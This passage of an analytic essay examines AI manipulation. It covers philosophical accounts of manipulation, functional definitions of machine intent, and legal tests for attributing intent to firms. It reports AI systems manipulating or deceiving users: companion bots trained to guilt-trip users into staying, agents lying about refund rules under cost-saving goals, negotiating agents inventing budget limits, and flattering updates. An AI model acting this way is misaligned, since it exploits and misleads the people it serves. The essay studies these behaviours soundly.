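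### Manipulation without a manipulator

In a separate proposal in the same chapter, Klenk focuses on the person being influenced and argues that their behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way. He defines an injustice as the violation of a right or entitlement, even a minor one. He asks readers to imagine Iago as a robot. Othello would believe the same falsehood for the same reason and would have just as good a complaint, whether or not the robot had intentions. Othello was entitled to the truth, and the violation of that entitlement explains what he did.

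One objection is that injustices help to explain much behaviour that involves no manipulation. In an example from David Enoch, kidnappers lock a woman in a cellar that contains almost nothing but a piano, and she learns to play and comes to love it. The injustice helps to explain her passion, but nobody manipulated her into it. Klenk replies that the injustice is not essential to the explanation, because she would have developed the same passion in similar circumstances without any injustice. This may be right, but the account then depends heavily on the phrase "in the right way", for which he does not offer a full theory.

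One of Klenk's own examples is harder to accept. He describes low underpasses that prevent some of a city's residents from reaching a public beach, and concludes that the city's architecture is manipulating them because all residents are entitled to use the beach. It seems more natural to say that the architecture is keeping them out. Applying the account also requires knowing what people are entitled to, so it cannot be used to discover those entitlements.

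### The goodbye and sponsored book cases

The five accounts give different verdicts on two of the example cases.

| Account | Goodbye case | Sponsored book case |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Probably not manipulative, because the plea is open | Manipulative if the reader could not easily discover the payment and the assistant exploits her trust |
| Trickery | Manipulative only if someone, or the system, aims at misplaced guilt | Manipulative if the firm aims to make her think the advice is impartial |
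| Pressure | Manipulative if the plea exploits her attachment | Not manipulative |
| Indifference | Manipulative, because training selected the plea for session length | Manipulative if the payment, and not the reader's tastes, explains the recommendation |
| Injustice | Depends on whether she has a right not to receive such pleas | Depends on whether she is entitled to know about the payment |

The woman in the goodbye case can see that the character is asking her to stay, but she may not know that training favoured such pleas because they lengthen sessions. A defender of the hidden-influence account could say that the firm hides this reason from her. Klenk points out, however, that if hiding how a message came about were enough to make it manipulative, any unlabelled text from an AI system would be manipulative, including an accurate weather report.

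The trickery account has a different difficulty with the plea. If the character cannot be lonely, guilt about leaving it alone is misplaced, so the user's emotion falls short of the ideal. But the firm trained the system for longer sessions, and training would have produced jokes if they had worked better than guilt. A system that optimises sales or session length may therefore regularly cause errors without aiming to. The plea counts as trickery only if the system's own choices can amount to an aim, or if the firm learns what the system is doing and keeps it for that reason.

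In the sponsored book case, people at the firm decided not to mention the payment. They may say they only wanted to sell the book. This defence is weak if the sale depends on the reader's belief that the advice is impartial, because someone who wants a result usually also intends the means. The defence is stronger if the reader would have bought the book anyway. In the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a "Sponsored" label did not significantly reduce the share of people who chose a promoted book, so false beliefs about impartiality may explain fewer sales than one would expect.

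Barnhill's practical advice is useful when verdicts are this divided. She suggests identifying the feature that led people to call an influence manipulative, and then asking whether influence of that kind is a problem. In the goodbye case, the feature is an appeal to loneliness that the character may not feel. In the sponsored book case, it is a payment that the reader would probably want to know about. People can object to either without first agreeing on a definition of manipulation.

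### Does the indifference account condemn ordinary advertising?

Most advertisers choose whatever sells, whether or not it gives people reasons to buy. A soft drink company, for example, plays a cheerful song because the song helps sell the drink. If indifference to reasons is enough to make influence manipulative, nearly all such advertising is manipulative, and so is wearing a suit to a job interview to make a good impression. Klenk himself uses the interview example against a rival account, arguing that dressing up does not look like manipulation.

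Klenk's account would protect some informative advertising, but not all of it. Against a rival account, on which people manipulate whenever they do not care if the result is reasonable for the other person, Klenk objects that a marketer can put up a poster listing the real benefits of a new medicine without caring about the goals of everyone who walks past, and not be manipulating anyone. On his own account, whether she manipulates depends on whether she chose the poster because it shows people their reasons. Suppose she tested two posters, one with the facts and one with a smiling family, and used the facts because they sold more. She would then be in the same position as the politician with the good arguments, whom Klenk counts as a manipulator. The account clears her only if she would have rejected the smiling family even if it had sold just as well.

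Klenk can accept this result because he does not define manipulation as wrong. In his view, parents often manipulate small children, and lovers often manipulate each other, without doing anything objectionable. Whether manipulation is wrong depends on whether the situation calls for persuasion instead. This makes the account consistent, but it also means a firm's indifference does not settle whether it has wronged anyone. We need a separate argument for why a firm owes the users of its AI assistant more than an advertiser owes people who pass its billboard. One plausible reason is that people ask the assistant for advice.

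Klenk admits that all generative AI might turn out to be manipulative on his account, which would blur the line between its legitimate and illegitimate uses. He suggests comparing what a system produced with what it would have produced if its aim had been to reveal reasons. Salvi and colleagues made nearly this comparison when they tested a persuasive chatbot against one that described every book neutrally. The persuasive chatbot attached far more warnings to the unsponsored books, and it is hard to see how this helped readers choose.

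Indifference therefore fails as a test of wrongdoing, as the objection claims, but the concept still helps in examining how a firm works. If a firm measures only sales, nothing in its process will stop a misleading message that sells well. Discarding successful messages because they mislead people is some evidence that a firm is not indifferent.

### Deception and lying

Ethicists use "deception" to mean causing a false belief on purpose. Lying is usually defined as stating something one believes to be false, intending the listener to believe it. Lying is narrower than deception because it requires a statement, but broader because it doesn't require that anyone believe the statement.

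A true statement can deceive, as Ben's remark about the builders showed. An assistant could deceive a reader in the same way by warning her that a rival novel starts slowly without mentioning that the sponsored one does too. Omission, as in the sponsored book case, is harder to judge because the assistant only leaves an existing belief in place. It looks most like deception when the listener can reasonably expect the speaker to mention the missing fact, as she can when she has asked for a recommendation.

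If a chatbot has no beliefs, it cannot lie on the usual definition, which requires saying something one believes to be false. Klenk suggests that generative AI is better described as bullshitting, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speaking without regard for the truth. This description fits the false refund case, in which the chatbot produced a plausible policy that the shop did not have. It fits less well when a model states the correct policy in answer to a neutral question but denies it when given a cost-saving goal, as several models did in KnownLieBench. In those cases, the false answer depends on the goal, much as a human lie would.

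The customer with the headphones has the same false belief and the same loss whether the chatbot lied, bullshitted or malfunctioned. Klenk's example of the robot Iago supports this point, and he notes that Sharkey and Sharkey (2020) argue similarly about deception. Which of these the chatbot did matters more when she decides whom to blame and what to expect next. A human lie can be insulting in a way that a wrong clock is not, because the liar has decided that misleading the listener is acceptable. If the chatbot's answer involved no such decision, she may still have been harmed, but any insult must come from how the firm built, tested or supervised the system.

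Companion apps raise a further problem when a character expresses feelings. The character in the goodbye case says it will be lonely, and the user may believe that it is really suffering. If she does and the system feels nothing, the plea has given her a false belief. Asking the system cannot settle what it feels, because training on session length would favour the plea whether or not the system felt anything. A firm that presents the loneliness as real is therefore making a claim for which it has no good evidence.

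The user may instead know that the character is a program. She can still feel guilty, just as people cry at films without believing that anyone has died. In that case she is not deceived about whether the character is lonely, but Klenk describes a broader sense of deception that includes misleading someone about one's aims or methods. The plea could be deceptive in that sense, because it sounds like a personal request and conceals the commercial reason training favoured it.

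### Why manipulation is wrong, when it is

Manipulation often harms people, which makes it worse. In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that manipulated choices may serve the manipulator's welfare rather than the chooser's. But harm cannot be the only objection. Most people think tricking a friend into a healthier diet is at least somewhat wrong, even if she benefits. Similarly, the reader in the sponsored book case may love the novel and still feel that the firm has wronged her.

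A common explanation is that manipulation undermines autonomy, or a person's ability to govern her own life. Susser and colleagues hold that an autonomous person can consider her options and act on them, and endorses her goals and reasons on reflection. They argue that manipulation can lead people towards goals they have not chosen, or make them act for reasons that are not really their own.

Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and Online Manipulation*, deny that manipulation reduces autonomy by definition, in the way that a bachelor is unmarried by definition. They think the link has to be checked in each case, as we would have to check whether a particular bottle is plastic, so anyone who claims that a technology reduces autonomy needs evidence.

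Their main example is an imaginary app called Breakthrough, which reminds people of their goals and prompts them to question social conventions. A user named Cordula drops several old friends and trains for a triathlon, and on reflection she fully endorses her new life. Klenk and Hancock say she is autonomous but still seems manipulated. The example is not very convincing, because an app that keeps asking people to examine their reasons is not obviously manipulative. Their demand for evidence is still reasonable. The woman in the goodbye case stayed for another twenty minutes, but that alone does not show she has lost control of her evenings. Better evidence would be that users regularly fail to leave when they have decided to, or regret the time afterwards.

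Sarah Buss goes further and doubts that autonomy explains much of what is wrong with manipulation. Buss argues that a manipulated person still makes her own choice, and that people who value their autonomy may welcome some manipulation, for example in courtship. Critics can reply that false beliefs make it harder for people to achieve their goals, even when the choice is still their own. This reply works better for the false refund than for the plea, because the false refund frustrated the customer's plan to try the headphones at no risk.

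Disrespect may better explain what is wrong with the plea. Claudia Mills writes that a manipulator treats reasons as "causal levers" and cares only whether they move the other person. Massimo Renzo argues that manipulators use people's own capacity to respond to reasons to serve the manipulators' ends. The woman stays out of kindness to someone who seems lonely, and the firm earns money from her kindness. This would be wrong even if she enjoyed the twenty minutes. But only someone capable of respect can show disrespect, so the complaint is about the firm, and it is stronger if the firm knows what its system does.

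Few philosophers think that manipulation is always wrong. Noggle's encyclopedia entry describes an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. The interrogator may have done something bad for a good enough reason, or he may have done nothing wrong at all. Misdirection in a game seems not to be wrong at all, because the players have agreed to it. Aylsworth similarly argues that advertising that shapes people's desires is justifiable when they accept, or would accept, the process.

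On that view, someone who asks a companion app to nag her about smoking has little to complain about when it makes her feel guilty. A user who creates a jealous boyfriend character has also accepted some jealousy. But she may have accepted it only as part of a story, and might object if she learned that the firm had trained the character to use jealousy to keep her online.

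## Whether an AI system can be said to intend a result

On the trickery account, the plea in the goodbye case is manipulative only if someone or something aims to cause misplaced guilt. No employee wrote the plea or asked for it, so only the system itself could have that aim. Several researchers have proposed definitions of intent that investigators can apply without first deciding whether a machine has a mind. Under these definitions of functional intent, a system intends a result if its choices depend on the results it expects from them.

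### Incentives and intent

Carroll and colleagues describe manipulation by AI systems along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour would raise its reward during training. It has intent if it arrives at the behaviour through something like reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects an objective. Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change what she does, believes or wants. On one definition they discuss, an action harms a person if she would have been better off overall without it.

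A case can score high on one axis and low on another. The customer in the false refund case loses money and cannot tell that the chatbot made up the policy, but the chatbot may have had no incentive to make it up. In the goodbye case, the incentive is obvious but the harm is slight.

Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. They classify influence that a person knows about as persuasion if she accepts it and as coercion if she does not. This would mean that Janice's father, who openly makes her feel guilty about her trip to New York, is coercing her, even though he makes no threat.

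An incentive shows what training would reward, but not what the system has learned. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system may fail to pursue an incentive because it had too little data, training or capacity. It may also learn to pursue something else. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) discusses a video game called CoinRun, in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right. When researchers later put it in front of the trained player, the player ignored it and ran on to the end of the level. The system had been rewarded for collecting coins but had learned to go right. A companion system rewarded for long sessions could similarly learn to pursue something that tends to accompany them, such as emotional replies from users.

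A system can also produce rewarded behaviour by accident. During training, developers often have a system try random actions to discover their effects. Carroll and colleagues argue that if one of these actions is a harmful, covert message, the system has produced it accidentally, even though it earns a reward. Once the reward has made such messages common, they can no longer be called accidental.

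### Formal definitions

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) separates intending an action from intending a result. It assumes an agent that has beliefs about the likely effects of each action and assigns a numerical value, or utility, to each outcome. The agent intended an action if it performed the action, had an alternative, and expected no alternative to bring more utility. This definition alone does not identify which result the agent intended.

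For results, their basic idea is that an agent intends a result if it would not have acted as it did had the action made no difference to that result. More exactly, an agent that does *a* intends to affect an outcome *O* if there is an alternative *a′* for which

EU(a) ≤ EU(a′, with O fixed as a would have left it)

where EU is expected utility. If the agent could have the outcome anyway, some other action would be at least as good. Agents often act for several reasons at once, so *O* may be part of a larger set of outcomes, but the set must not include anything unnecessary. Of the values of *O* that the agent thinks its action could produce, it intends the one it prefers. A surgeon whose patient dies in a risky cancer operation therefore intended to affect whether the patient lived, but did not intend the death.

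Ward and colleagues found a problem with how Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition moves from affecting an outcome to intending a particular value of it. They imagine a video recommender that earns reward when the user watches. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which earns a high reward but is outside the recommender's control. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the recommender intends only the "watching" that occurs while the user is asleep, because that is the best possible outcome. Ward and colleagues instead propose that an agent intends to cause an outcome if another action would be just as good for the agent, were it guaranteed to cause the same outcome. Under their definition, the recommender intends the watching it causes with addictive videos, but not the hours when the user is asleep.

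*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) bases its definition of direct intent on criminal law. An agent directly intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, can observe or infer the result, foresees that its action can cause the result, and aims at it. The aim may be explicit or implicit. An implicit aim requires only that the agent had another action it expected to be less likely to cause the result. The result doesn't have to be probable. An assassin who fires from a great distance and happens to hit has still killed intentionally, so a plea that usually fails could also be intentional.

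Ashton adds that an agent intends whatever steps are necessary to reach its goal. It can also "obliquely" intend a side effect it regards as almost certain. His example is a man who blows up a plane to collect the insurance. The man doesn't want the passengers to die, but he knows they will if the bomb works. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, he would not intend these deaths, since he would have planted the bomb even if everyone could survive. Criminal law can still treat them as intended, so the choice of definition matters most for foreseen side effects.

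Taken literally, Ashton's condition of implicit aim covers any result that the agent foresaw and could have made less likely. That includes the pain of a visit to the dentist, which Ashton himself treats as a side effect. He defends the condition as a fair description of how courts infer a person's purpose from his actions.

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose testing whether a system would change its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, if its actions affected the world differently. The test doesn't require knowing what the system values. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit would adapt if its customers became more sensitive to price, whereas a rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

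### A worked example

In this invented example, a companion system chooses between two replies to "goodnight", and its reward is the expected number of extra minutes plus the user's rating. A plea to stay keeps the user for ten more minutes 40 percent of the time and earns no rating. A plain goodbye does so 5 percent of the time and earns a rating of 1. The table shows the expected reward for each reply, first with these numbers and then with one factor made the same for both.

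| Situation | Plea | Plain goodbye | Better reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| As things are | 0.40 × 10 + 0 = 4.0 | 0.05 × 10 + 1 = 1.5 | Plea |
| Chance of staying fixed at 5% | 0.05 × 10 + 0 = 0.5 | 0.05 × 10 + 1 = 1.5 | Goodbye |
| Chance of staying fixed at 40% | 0.40 × 10 + 0 = 4.0 | 0.40 × 10 + 1 = 5.0 | Goodbye |
| Rating fixed at 0 | 0.40 × 10 + 0 = 4.0 | 0.05 × 10 + 0 = 0.5 | Plea |

The system normally pleads with the user to stay. If pleading did not make the user more likely to stay, the system would say goodbye instead, so it passes Kenton and colleagues' test. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula requires a comparison in which the user has a 40 percent chance of staying, the plea's success rate, whichever reply the system chooses. The system would again say goodbye, because that reply also earns a rating. The system therefore pleads in order to keep the user. It would still plead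 if the rating were zero whichever reply it chose, so losing the rating is only a side effect of pleading.

Ashton's definition gives the same answer if the system can detect whether the user stays and foresees that pleading makes her more likely to stay. The system had an alternative that was less likely to keep her.

### The trained system and the process that trained it

Kenton and colleagues' test can have different results for a finished system and for the process that produced it. A thermostat alone fails the test because it would not adapt if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat together with its design process passes, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues say the same about most systems trained by reward, since the policy stays fixed after training unless someone retrains it.

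Suppose users of a companion app grew tired of its pleas and began to leave sooner when they received one. The deployed model might go on pleading for months, but retraining would remove the pleas. On this test, the aim of keeping users would belong to the training process. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) similarly assesses intent at the level of design and counts an outcome as intentional if causing it is the reason an algorithm has its structure.

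A language model is less rigid than a thermostat because it can respond to new information within a conversation. If a user writes that being begged to stay makes her log off faster, the model may stop begging. But it cannot detect a trend across a million users unless someone gives it the figures.

Kenton and colleagues also show that a firm cannot always remove a system's aim by changing what it measures. Some researchers had proposed rewarding a recommender for clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of real clicks, so that the recommender would gain nothing by changing the user's opinions. But if the firm builds that model from past behaviour, a change in how people respond to content will change the predictions, and therefore the recommender's policy. The recommender may still influence people in a goal-directed way. The same could be true of a system that learns to sell to simulated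 customers, if the firm builds the simulation from records of real ones.

### Where the tests break down

The worked example is easy because it gives the probabilities and rewards, whereas a real language model does not come with a list of expected minutes for each reply. Some systems learn which actions earn rewards without explicitly predicting what those actions will cause. Ashton suggests that such systems still plan implicitly, because rewards from later states feed back into earlier choices, but an investigator may find no explicit prediction to examine.

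Ward and colleagues therefore offer a version of their test that uses only behaviour. The investigator changes the situation so that the result is already guaranteed, then checks whether the system responds differently. When a user told GPT-4 that he might be having a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, it told him to call for help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended to get him to seek medical help.

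Another of their tests gave a misleading result. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user named the explosive and said he already knew how to make it. Read literally, this result implies that GPT-4 had translated the instructions to teach him, since it refused once he already had the knowledge. Ward and colleagues suggest two better explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or the name may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm. In either case, the investigators had meant to change one fact about the user but had also changed what the model knew or was trying to do.

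A model that pleads with a user to stay only because it imitates romantic fiction would probably pass the behavioural test without having made any plan to keep her. It would stop pleading once she said she would stay, since lovers in fiction do too. A better experiment would vary how often pleas succeed in training and see whether the model's behaviour changes. The success rate should not affect the pleading of a model that only imitates. Outsiders can rarely run this experiment because only the firm can retrain its model.

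A model's apparent aims also depend on the prompt. Ward and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit, stopped once the user said the word, and kept hinting when the user said "apple" instead. Without the instruction, it would presumably not have pursued this aim. The customer service agents in KnownLieBench likewise made false claims far more often when their prompt included a cost-saving goal. An investigator therefore has to test a commercial model with the prompt that the firm actually used, because it makes little sense to ask what the model intends in general.

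The prompt can also change what a model treats as true. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that a description of a situation may change a model's beliefs, lead it to play a role, or give it a reason to mislead. These are hard to tell apart from outside. A customer service model that denies a refund might be lying to save the company money, or playing an employee at a shop that gives no refunds. KnownLieBench reduces this problem by first checking that the model can state the correct rule, but it does so in a neutral context. Ignoring the model's beliefs and recording only when it says something false would be enough for many consumer protection purposes, but this cannot distinguish a lie from an error.

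### Aiming at a longer session or at a false belief

Even if a system clearly aims to keep the user, it may not aim to deceive her. Suppose the plea in the worked example makes her believe that the character is lonely. Whether the system intends this belief depends on how the plea works.

Perhaps she stays because of the false belief, and anyone who held it would stay 40 percent of the time, even after a plain goodbye. If we assume she holds the belief whichever reply the system sends, the goodbye scores 5.0 and the plea 4.0. The system would then choose the goodbye over the plea, so the false belief was a means of keeping her, and the system intended it. But perhaps she stays only because the plea includes a question and she feels she should answer. In that case, under the same assumption, the plea still scores 4.0 and the goodbye 1.5. The system would still choose the plea, so the belief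 is a side effect.

De Freitas and colleagues found that guilt did not explain why people kept writing after a manipulative farewell. This somewhat supports the idea that a false belief that the character is lonely is a side effect, at least for people who have just met the character.

A system can still obliquely intend a side effect if it regards that effect as almost certain. However, a system that learns only from session length may have no estimate of what users believe, and it then fails to meet Ashton's conditions for intending the belief. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge the related problem that intention depends on which variables the investigator puts in the model. If the investigator treats "believes the character is lonely" and "stays" as a single outcome, a system that aims at one will appear to aim at the other.

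In KnownLieBench, the false belief is more closely connected to the agent's aim. An agent that wants to avoid a cash refund tells the customer that a refund is impossible, and the lie saves money mainly if the customer believes it. If the agent's choice depends on this effect, it intends the belief as a means. The experiment changed the agent's goal, so it did not test this directly. A direct test would keep the goal and tell the agent that the customer had already agreed to accept store credit. If the agent then described the refund rules correctly, that would be good evidence that it had been lying to save money.

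The chatbot in the false refund case has no such connection to a goal. It would probably have invented the same thirty-day policy even if doing so had lost the shop a sale. It therefore did not functionally intend to mislead the customer, although it did mislead her.

### Two experiments with AI agents

In *The Phantom Agent* (2026), the legal scholars Gervais and Nay report two experiments on whether AI agents behave in ways that courts treat as signs of intent in people. In one, they told an agent to build a small web server that required users to log in. Over fifty trials, they obstructed the agent with missing software, file permission errors, network port conflicts and corrupted settings, varying the order and severity of these failures. The agent sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different task. It hardly ever just repeated a failed command, and instead tried other methods,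 sometimes in another programming language. It completed the task most often when all four kinds of failure occurred together, apparently because small repairs were then useless and it had to start again with a new approach.

This is good evidence that an agent can keep to a goal while changing its methods. It is weaker evidence of the kind of intent that matters for manipulation, because the researchers had told the agent what to achieve. In the goodbye case, the question is whether a system aims at a result nobody asked for. The experiment also omitted the most direct test of intent, which would have been to tell the agent that a working server already existed.

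The other experiment is closer to commercial deception. Two agents negotiated a software licence in each of one hundred sessions. The researchers told the buyer to keep costs low, stay flexible and obtain the source code, and told the seller to maximise revenue, protect its intellectual property and ensure compliance. Neither received model contracts or advice on tactics. Every session ended in an agreement, usually in fewer than half the permitted rounds. The agents wrote contract terms that were not in their instructions. They also consistently misled each other, opening with extreme offers and citing budget ceilings and cost constraints that did not exist.

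Gervais and Nay call this strategic deception and describe it as a predictable result of giving agents such goals. However, the agents may have imitated human negotiators, as may also have happened in the haggling experiment by Miceli-Barone and colleagues. To test whether the agents lied because lying worked, the researchers could have told the buyer that the seller would ignore any claim about budgets, and checked whether the invented ceilings disappeared.

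Gervais and Nay accept that their experiments took place in controlled settings, tested only some aspects of autonomy, and do not represent all AI systems. They also say the results do not establish consciousness or moral agency. An AI coding agent, Claude Code, designed and ran the experiments and made the preliminary evaluation with little human direction. Gervais and Nay present this as another example of machine autonomy, but it is also a reason to want independent replication.

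### The objection that machines have no intentions

Many people would say that none of this is intention. A person who intends to deceive a friend has a belief about the truth, wants the friend to believe something else, and usually knows what she is doing. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that language models have the intentionality or agency that people attribute to them. Grindrod argues that a model's words are about things in the world because the model produces them using a mapping between its internal states and those things. The paper responds that even if this is right, it does not follow that the model uses the mapping intentionally. A model's sentence could therefore be about a refund without anyone intending to mislead a customer with it.

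The philosopher John Searle argued that a computer's states have only "derived" meaning, which comes from the people who design it. The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin also treat AI programs as agents without intentions, and look for legal standards that do not require intent.

Defenders of functional intent can accept all of this. Carroll and colleagues state that they make no claim about a system's mind or moral status when they refer to its intent. The claim that a companion system intends to keep its user means that its replies depend on whether they keep her using it, which an experiment could disprove. This leaves open whether the system also wants her company.

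The reply succeeds, but it makes functional intent much less demanding than intent in the ordinary sense. A system can pass every test in this section without having decided, as a human liar does, that misleading someone is acceptable. Ward and colleagues concede that their behavioural definition may apply to any system that adapts when investigators change its situation, which is a very broad range. They consider the definition more appropriate the more closely a system resembles a rational agent.

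Functional intent is still useful when a firm says that a manipulative reply was a random error. If a system stops pleading with users to stay whenever the pleas no longer lengthen sessions, it was doing what its training had selected it to do, not malfunctioning. The firm's test records may show whether anyone there knew.

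## How intent is attributed to the firm

The firm in the goodbye case would probably tell a court that nobody chose to make its character plead with users to stay, because the system learned to do it. This may be a fair description of the training, but it is a limited defence. An employer who pays commission doesn't choose its salespeople's words either, yet it may know very well what they tell customers. Likewise, people at the firm may have wanted the pleas, known about them, suspected them or failed to look.

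A company also has no mind, so a court that requires intent needs a rule for attributing it. The court can treat a particular person's state of mind as the company's, or it can look for the company's state of mind in how the business operates.

### From purpose to negligence

The Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law, ranks four states of mind: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence (Gervais and Nay). Courts often accept wilful blindness in place of knowledge, though the code does not make it a separate level. Civil courts use the same words, but the definitions vary somewhat between countries and kinds of claim. The table gives the usual meaning of each state of mind and some evidence that would support it in the goodbye case.

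| State of mind | Usual meaning | Possible evidence in the goodbye case |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Wanting the result | A design memo asks for characters that make users feel guilty about leaving |
| Knowledge | Being practically certain of the result | A test shows that the system pleads and that pleas raise retention, and managers release it |
| Wilful blindness | Believing that something is very likely and deliberately avoiding confirmation | An engineer warns about pleas, and a manager cancels the test so that there will be no report |
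| Recklessness | Being aware of a serious risk and taking it without good reason | Managers read complaints about guilt trips and change nothing |
| Negligence | Missing a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed | Nobody thinks of testing farewells, although researchers have published findings about similar apps |

Evidence of intent has to concern the particular effect alleged. A memo setting a goal of longer sessions proves an intent to lengthen sessions, a common commercial aim that most television producers share. It does not prove that anyone wanted users to feel guilty or to believe that the character was lonely. A test showing that the character's pleas raise retention is stronger evidence, because managers who read the results and then release the system know how it keeps users longer. Even then, they may not know what users believe about the character.

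A decision not to test is harder to classify. In *Global-Tech v SEB* (2011), a patent case that Gervais and Nay cite, the US Supreme Court required deliberate action to avoid learning a fact that the defendant thought highly probable. The manager who cancels the test after a warning probably meets that standard. A firm that leaves farewells out of its test plan for lack of time does not, though it may be negligent.

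Inferring intent from knowledge is harder when a firm has a very large number of users. In tort law, a person can intend a harm without desiring it if she knows that it is substantially certain to follow. If a firm's companion chatbot handles a million goodbyes a day, and the firm knows that it pleads with the user to stay in a third of them, the firm can be certain that many users will receive a plea. But a car maker is also certain that some of its cars will kill people, and we don't usually say that it intends the deaths. One difference is that the car maker gains nothing from a crash, whereas the chatbot firm makes money when the plea keeps users talking.

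### Whose mind counts as the company's

The traditional English rule attributes to a company only the state of mind of the senior people who represent its "directing mind and will", such as the board or the managing director. In *Catching the corporate conscience* (2022), the legal scholar Elise Bant argues that this rule suits small companies but fails for large ones, where knowledge is spread among many employees and stays below board level. At a firm that sells AI companions, one team might choose session length as the training goal while another reads the complaints, without any director learning that the AI character begs users to stay.

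American courts are more flexible. Gervais and Nay note that these courts can convict a corporation by treating one employee's state of mind as the company's, or by adding together what several employees knew. If an engineer knows that training rewards long sessions and a support worker knows that the AI guilt-trips users, a court could treat the company as knowing both facts. However, there may be no one at the company who knew both, so the combined knowledge is weak evidence that anyone decided to mislead or pressure users.

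### The programmer's state of mind

A court can also ask what the programmer knew. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal did so for contracts that two computer programs had made without human involvement. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with an automated program. After a fault in Quoine's software, B2C2's program sold currency at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued.

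Quoine relied on the doctrine of unilateral mistake. *Algorithmic contracts* explains that this doctrine applies when one party is mistaken about a fundamental term of a contract and the other party knows about the mistake. Nobody at B2C2 was watching when its program made the trades, so the court had to decide whose knowledge mattered.

The majority looked to Mr Boonen, who had programmed B2C2's software. According to the law firm WongPartnership, in *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading*, the court asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the program's offer, and whether he had acted to take advantage of that mistake. According to Asia Law Network, the court found that Boonen had no actual knowledge of the mistake, and Quoine's defence failed.

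This approach made sense because B2C2's program was deterministic, so the same input always produced the same output under rules Boonen had set. A court could trace a trade back to a rule and ask why he had written it. In the goodbye case nobody wrote a rule about pleading, so a strict application of *Quoine* would favour the firm. It would also overlook the manager who chose session length as the goal but may never have written any code.

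The court's view of timing is more useful. The trial court had considered only what Boonen knew when he wrote the software, but the Court of Appeal considered what he knew up to the moment of the contract. By analogy, a companion firm that had read test results or complaints before the woman typed "goodnight" could not rely on having been innocent when training began. *Quoine* is a limited precedent because it concerned knowledge of someone else's mistake, which neither company had set out to cause.

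### Reading intent from a company's systems

Bant proposes that courts stop searching for a guilty individual and examine how the company operates. In her model of systems intentionality, a company's systems, policies and practices both reveal its state of mind and embody it. She compares a system to a recipe. A cook who claims to follow a cake recipe but produces pancakes may have made a mistake the first few times. If the cook keeps following the same steps and starts charging for the pancakes, the cook intends to make pancakes. Using a programmable food processor would not change that intent, and Bant argues that automating a company's processes does not change the company's intent either.

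Intent is attributed to the company based on the system it actually runs, even if its official policy differs. Relevant evidence includes sales scripts, staff incentives, refund terms and how the company handles complaints. For an AI product, the closest equivalents would be the system prompt, the optimisation objective and the tests a version must pass before release.

Bant is sceptical of companies that blame misconduct on a "systems error". In her view, a genuine error generally requires some failure in the system, such as a missed step. If a firm rewards long sessions and the model learns to plead with users to stay, the training has worked as designed. The firm could reply that it never wanted this side effect, and what it does after discovering the pleas is good evidence of whether that is true. Leaving them in place for a year would suggest that the firm intended them. OpenAI, by contrast,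 withdrew its flattering ChatGPT update within days.

Bant's model is somewhat harder to apply to results that occur only sometimes. Under it, a court could find that a company specifically intended a result if its system is apt to produce that result and always or usually does. In the audit by De Freitas and colleagues, about one in seven of Chai's farewells was manipulative, which is less than "usually" but not rare. Recklessness fits such cases better. Bant argues that courts can find it when a system repeatedly causes harm, the company takes no steps to check or correct it, and continuing is unreasonable.

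Australian courts have received the model fairly well. A royal commission on the Crown casino in Melbourne used it in 2021. The High Court of Australia gave it a more important endorsement in *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024). A college offering vocational courses funded by government loans had removed safeguards from its enrolment process that protected people who might sign up unwittingly or for unsuitable courses. The court held this to be unconscionable, a term in Australian consumer law for seriously unacceptable commercial conduct. The law firm Ashurst notes in *High Court finds removing customer safeguards can lead to unconscionable conduct* that the court reached this result without evidence that the decision makers wanted students to suffer.

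Bant reports in *Rethinking Corporate Groups* (2025) that two of the seven judges, Gordon and Edelman, used reasoning consistent with her model to find that the college had acted knowingly and intentionally. Gordon wrote that corporations "think" and act through systems. The legal scholar Ben Chester Cheong says two more judges, Steward and Beech-Jones, supported Gordon's reasoning, but Bant says only that this is arguable. She also calls the court's endorsement partial, because it was limited to the issues in the case.

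Four judges may therefore have accepted some version of the idea, but they were applying a particular statute, and courts may or may not extend the idea to common-law fraud. The facts were also easier than those of the goodbye case, since people at the college had decided to remove safeguards they knew were protecting students. The nearest parallel would be a companion firm that switched off a filter that blocked guilt trips because sessions had become shorter.

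### What Trivago's ranking proved

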